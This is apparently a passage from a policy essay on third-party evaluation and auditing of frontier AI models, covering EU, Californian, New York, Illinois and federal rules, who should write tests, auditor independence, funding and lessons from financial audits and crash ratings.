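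The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign it to test their models for serious risks and also to have "independent external evaluators" test them. An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. The company must give evaluators enough access, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, whereas METR had ten to test Mythos 5.1.

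Companies also need permission to store or analyse the evaluator's questions or the model's answers. This rule would prevent a lot of contamination if companies obeyed it, but an evaluator can't easily check whether they do without something like Google DeepMind's double-blind method.

The duty to use outsiders has two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that counts as safe. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences. The company must also expect no new kind of danger and know of no other difference that would make the new model riskier.

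The company can run those benchmarks itself, so its own results can help determine whether anyone outside the company tests the model. This gives the company a reason to want a low score, which it could easily get by using a weak harness. The Code requires serious elicitation, which should limit this. Strong new models will rarely qualify to skip outside testing anyway, because they usually score higher than their predecessors.

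The other exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It may go ahead without an outside test but must treat the lack of one as an extra source of uncertainty. A small developer might well need this exception, but OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to argue that nobody wanted to test their models.

After a launch, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest protections, unless the model falls under the first exception. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's 2025 contracts were much more restrictive because they required its written approval before publication.

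The Commission's AI Office receives the full results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of questions and answers from each relevant test. A regulator can learn a lot from them about how a test is graded. The public gets at most a summary, and only where the risks make one necessary.

The Commission may also run tests itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a provision in the draft rules for these evaluations that would let the Commission's evaluators examine a model's weights and have every level of access that the company gives its employees.

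California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. It applies in full to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), these developers must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though they could comply by stating that none were.

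The Act requires more of a company that makes promises. A large developer must follow its published framework, so if the framework commits it to outside testing, it must either arrange that testing or publish a revised framework and explain the change. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

An earlier draft of SB 53 included yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, since a regulator who sees only the company's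 own summary has little chance of noticing a subtle misstatement.

As introduced, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would also have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bills introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) and July (New York State Assembly, 2026) would add third-party verification.

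Illinois has gone further than either state. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo yearly audits by competent, financially independent auditors from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the American laws and bills as of October 2026.

Members of both parties in Congress introduced a stricter proposal, the FRONTIER AI Act, in July 2026. It would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. As of October, the bill had not advanced beyond introduction.

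Anthropic also offered Congress draft legislation in October, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Under that draft, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training.

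| Rule or proposal | Status | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to meet binding duties | Who runs the tests, and what the company reports |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Disclosure only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure only |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Who audits the company |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress | Who runs the assessments and, through CAISI's standards, partly how they work |
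| Amodei's proposal | Published November 2026 | Who runs the tests, and what the government may do about the results |

These rules and proposals deal mainly with severe risks. They barely address the coding and mathematics scores in a launch table, so a company may still choose the tests, the harness and the number of attempts.

### Who is best placed to write a test

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues split the choice of who develops a test into two steps. The first is to identify who could develop it, given the expertise, money, model access and classified information it requires. The second is to choose among those candidates based on speed, independence and whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work.

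The table applies this approach to five kinds of author. Thurnherr and colleagues consider governments, outside organisations and developers as options, but not standards bodies.

| Author | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know their own models best | Can use unreleased models, but rarely classified material | Weakest | Cheap for the public |
| Non-profits and universities | Deep in narrow fields | Seldom have security clearance | Good if donors and access don't interfere | Need grants |
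| Commercial firms | Know their customers' work | Seldom have security clearance | Depends on who their customers are | Fees, or part of their product budget |
| Governments | Have weapons specialists but must hire or contract AI experts | Can use classified material | Don't need the companies' money, but have aims of their own | High |
| Standards bodies | Broad, through committees | Poor, since they normally publish their work | Industry often sits on the committees | Low for each user, but slow |

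Even within biology, the best author depends on the test. Thurnherr and colleagues would have a government institute write a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, if the testers need to examine the model's inner workings. They choose a government institute because the test may require classified knowledge and a mistake could have very serious consequences.

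They would fund several outside groups to test how much a model helps people with unclassified biology, and perhaps also require companies to write tests that others can check. They recommend the same for hacking tests that need only ordinary access to the model. The Virology Capabilities Test fits this advice well, because writing it required no classified information.

Whether others can check a test matters more than who wrote it. OpenAI had a conflict of interest when it revised SWE-bench, but the tasks are public, so anyone can look for faults in them. Anthropic has the same kind of conflict with CoBench, but nobody outside the company can check the test in this way, so Anthropic has much less reason to fear that faults will be discovered.

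The paper has co-authors from SecureBio and Apollo Research, who have an interest in its advice because their organizations could expect to receive some of the grants it recommends. Its argument for having several groups compete to write tests is still sound, since a single government institute could lose its budget or choose a poor method.

Standards bodies are better suited to setting rules for running and reporting tests than to writing the tests. If a committee took two years to agree on a set of hacking tasks, the best models would have mastered them before they were published. Guidance on method lasts longer because testers can apply it to next year's questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, for example, advises on designing a protocol, eliciting a model's abilities, writing the code and finding bugs.

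### Audits and licensed evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit relies on what the company tells the auditor.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | When it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Now; it is the best of current practice |
| 2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
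| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The invented company Alder reported 62% on its hacking test and concluded that its model needed no extra protection. An auditor at the first level might rerun the test on the model Alder supplied. An auditor at the second level could ask for private records and look for other runs that scored above 70%. Only an auditor at the fourth level could rule out that Alder had deleted such runs or supplied a weaker model.

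The levels are useful because "audited" could otherwise describe any of these checks. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example after a major update. They would let auditors choose their own measures, so a company couldn't limit an audit to the benchmarks on which it looks best.

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. California created a voluntary licence for IVOs in September 2026, but no developer has to use an IVO. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five IVOs.

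Kalkar and colleagues describe how an IVO could resist pressure from a company. Before testing, the IVO would record a plan that names the model version, the methods and the evidence it needs. It would have to explain any later change to the plan, which would make it harder to run several tests and report only the most convenient one. If the company withheld information, an arbitrator could order its release. If that failed, the IVO could publish a finding of insufficient evidence, so that the company could not improve its result by hiding information.

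An IVO also couldn't sell advice to the companies it assesses. Under this rule, Goodfire would probably have to choose between helping OpenAI debug its training runs and assessing the company.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine both the strongest models and particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. They are right that a virology score doesn't help a school choose a tutoring program. But several of them work for evaluation organisations that would gain from a larger market, and a duty to test ordinary products would require far more evaluators than exist.

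### Who should pay

If Alder chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be kind. Suppose the contract is worth $2 million a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Writing the harsh report then costs the evaluator an expected

(0.90 − 0.50) × $2 million = $800,000

A common fund could eliminate that cost. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the law would require every covered company to pay a fee based on how much work its models need. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages, whatever it found. Alder could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't choose a more lenient one.

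Compulsory payment is important because a voluntary AI fund could depend on a company choosing to keep contributing. Meta, for example, uses a trust that began with $130 million to fund an outside board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. The trust keeps Meta out of the board's daily spending, but the board can't continue indefinitely unless Meta adds more money.

New York will soon have part of such a system. Its law charges large developers a share of the new oversight office's costs. This levy pays for regulation rather than tests, but legislators could use it to pay for evaluations.

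Companies could still influence a fund by lobbying for a smaller levy or a sympathetic administrator. Funding also wouldn't give evaluators access to companies' models, so the law would have to guarantee that separately. But a fund would remove the most direct conflict of interest in the present system, which is that an evaluator can lose income by criticising a particular company.

### How auditing and crash ratings worked elsewhere

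Financial auditing shows that a legal duty to use outsiders isn't enough to ensure independence. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audits. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

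The PCAOB is funded by compulsory fees, but companies still choose and pay the auditors it inspects. Its inspection plans have also leaked. Former PCAOB staff who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits due for inspection, and KPMG staff used the lists to review those files beforehand. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Held-out AI test questions could leak the same way if someone who wrote them took a job with a developer.

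Credit ratings failed more seriously. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-approved agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. Official approval made the grades valuable and investors relied on them, but many turned out to be far too high because banks could choose who rated them. Illinois could repeat part of this mistake because its law requires financially independent auditors but, according to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify.

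Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as profit, but AI evaluators have no comparable standard for how much help with virology is dangerous. An AI auditor could still do narrower work today, such as confirming that Alder ran all 300 tasks, made one attempt at each and passed 186. This would help with launch tables, where the question is often how the company got the number.

Crash ratings avoid the payment problem better. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American testing group, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for injuries and damage. The institute usually buys its cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't withhold access or send in a specially strengthened car. An AI evaluator can similarly buy access to a model after launch, but insurers don't yet fund this on a similar scale.

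Carmakers still learned to pass the test. In 2012, the institute began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016, the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating. The improvements did protect drivers, but buyers could easily have thought the rating described the whole car.

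The US government's star ratings, by contrast, became too easy to earn. By the late 2000s, nearly every new car had four or five stars out of five, and the government made the tests harder for 2011 models. The ratings took well over a decade to saturate, much longer than FrontierMath. AI developers can also change a model or its protections overnight, whereas a car stays much the same after its crash test.

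Medicine may be a better guide for tests that need a company's secrets. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judges whether the drug is safe, and company fees have helped pay for its reviews since 1992. An AI regulator could similarly let developers run their own tests if it approved the set-up in advance and saw the result of every run. This would make it harder for developers to pick a favourable score, and the model's weights would never have to leave the company.

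Supporters of mandatory testing in Europe compare AI models with more ordinary products. The *Position Statement* from interface, a policy group, asks why AI models should be exempt from outside assessment when syringes and boilers are not. The comparison is fair as an argument about conflicts of interest, but it is less helpful for deciding how to test, because engineers know how boilers fail and can write a test that will still be valid in ten years.

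### Objections to mandatory testing

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company might pass a narrow test and then use the result to reassure customers or defend itself in court. This is a practical concern in Connecticut's pilot, where passing verification can support a company's side in civil cases. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would also give verification organisations immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would leave people harmed by a careless evaluation with little legal recourse against the evaluator.

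In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

These are good reasons to limit what a company may claim after a test. A public statement should name the model version and list what the evaluator didn't examine, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend. Courts should also treat a pass as one piece of evidence. These are weaker reasons to oppose testing altogether, because companies already publish their own reassuring results.

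Fixed tests also go out of date quickly. Leading companies release a model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. At that rate, a yearly test of one model would miss five out of six releases, and the FRONTIER AI Act's six-monthly assessment would miss two out of three unless it covered every new model. A law that named a particular benchmark would be worse, because the benchmark might be saturated before the law took effect, and developers would train for it in the meantime.

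The EU Code sensibly requires up-to-date methods without naming tests, but companies and regulators can then argue about which methods are good enough. Manheim observes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers use some benchmarks to improve their models and should ideally use others to report results. As a further safeguard, a regulator could keep some tests for reporting only and replace them regularly, though somebody would have to pay for the new questions.

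Mandates could also protect the largest companies from competition. A $2 million evaluation is trivial for OpenAI but could be a serious expense for a start-up. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company drafts the rules for its own industry. But SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small firms from its main duties, and a sliding levy would reduce the burden on mid-sized ones.

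The same danger applies to evaluators, but has received less attention. METR and large consulting firms could meet the requirements of a demanding licence more easily than a three-person university group could. If only a handful of organisations qualified, they would probably share methods, staff and blind spots. Licences for particular kinds of work would help, since a small biology group could then test models for biological risks without proving it could assess hacking.

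Governments aren't neutral either. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents outside assurance partly as a way to increase AI use and economic growth. A government with those aims may not want its own institute to embarrass a large investor. Governments also buy AI for military use and compete to have the best models. When the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, outsiders had little evidence to judge whether the order was justified.

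Secrecy makes this harder to correct. A government test that uses classified weapons knowledge may be the best available, but the public can't inspect its questions or rerun it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the licensing body from political changes, possibly by setting it up outside government, but it would still depend on politicians for its legal powers. Having more than one tester is probably a better safeguard, because a government institute, a non-profit and a commercial firm are unlikely to want the same answer.
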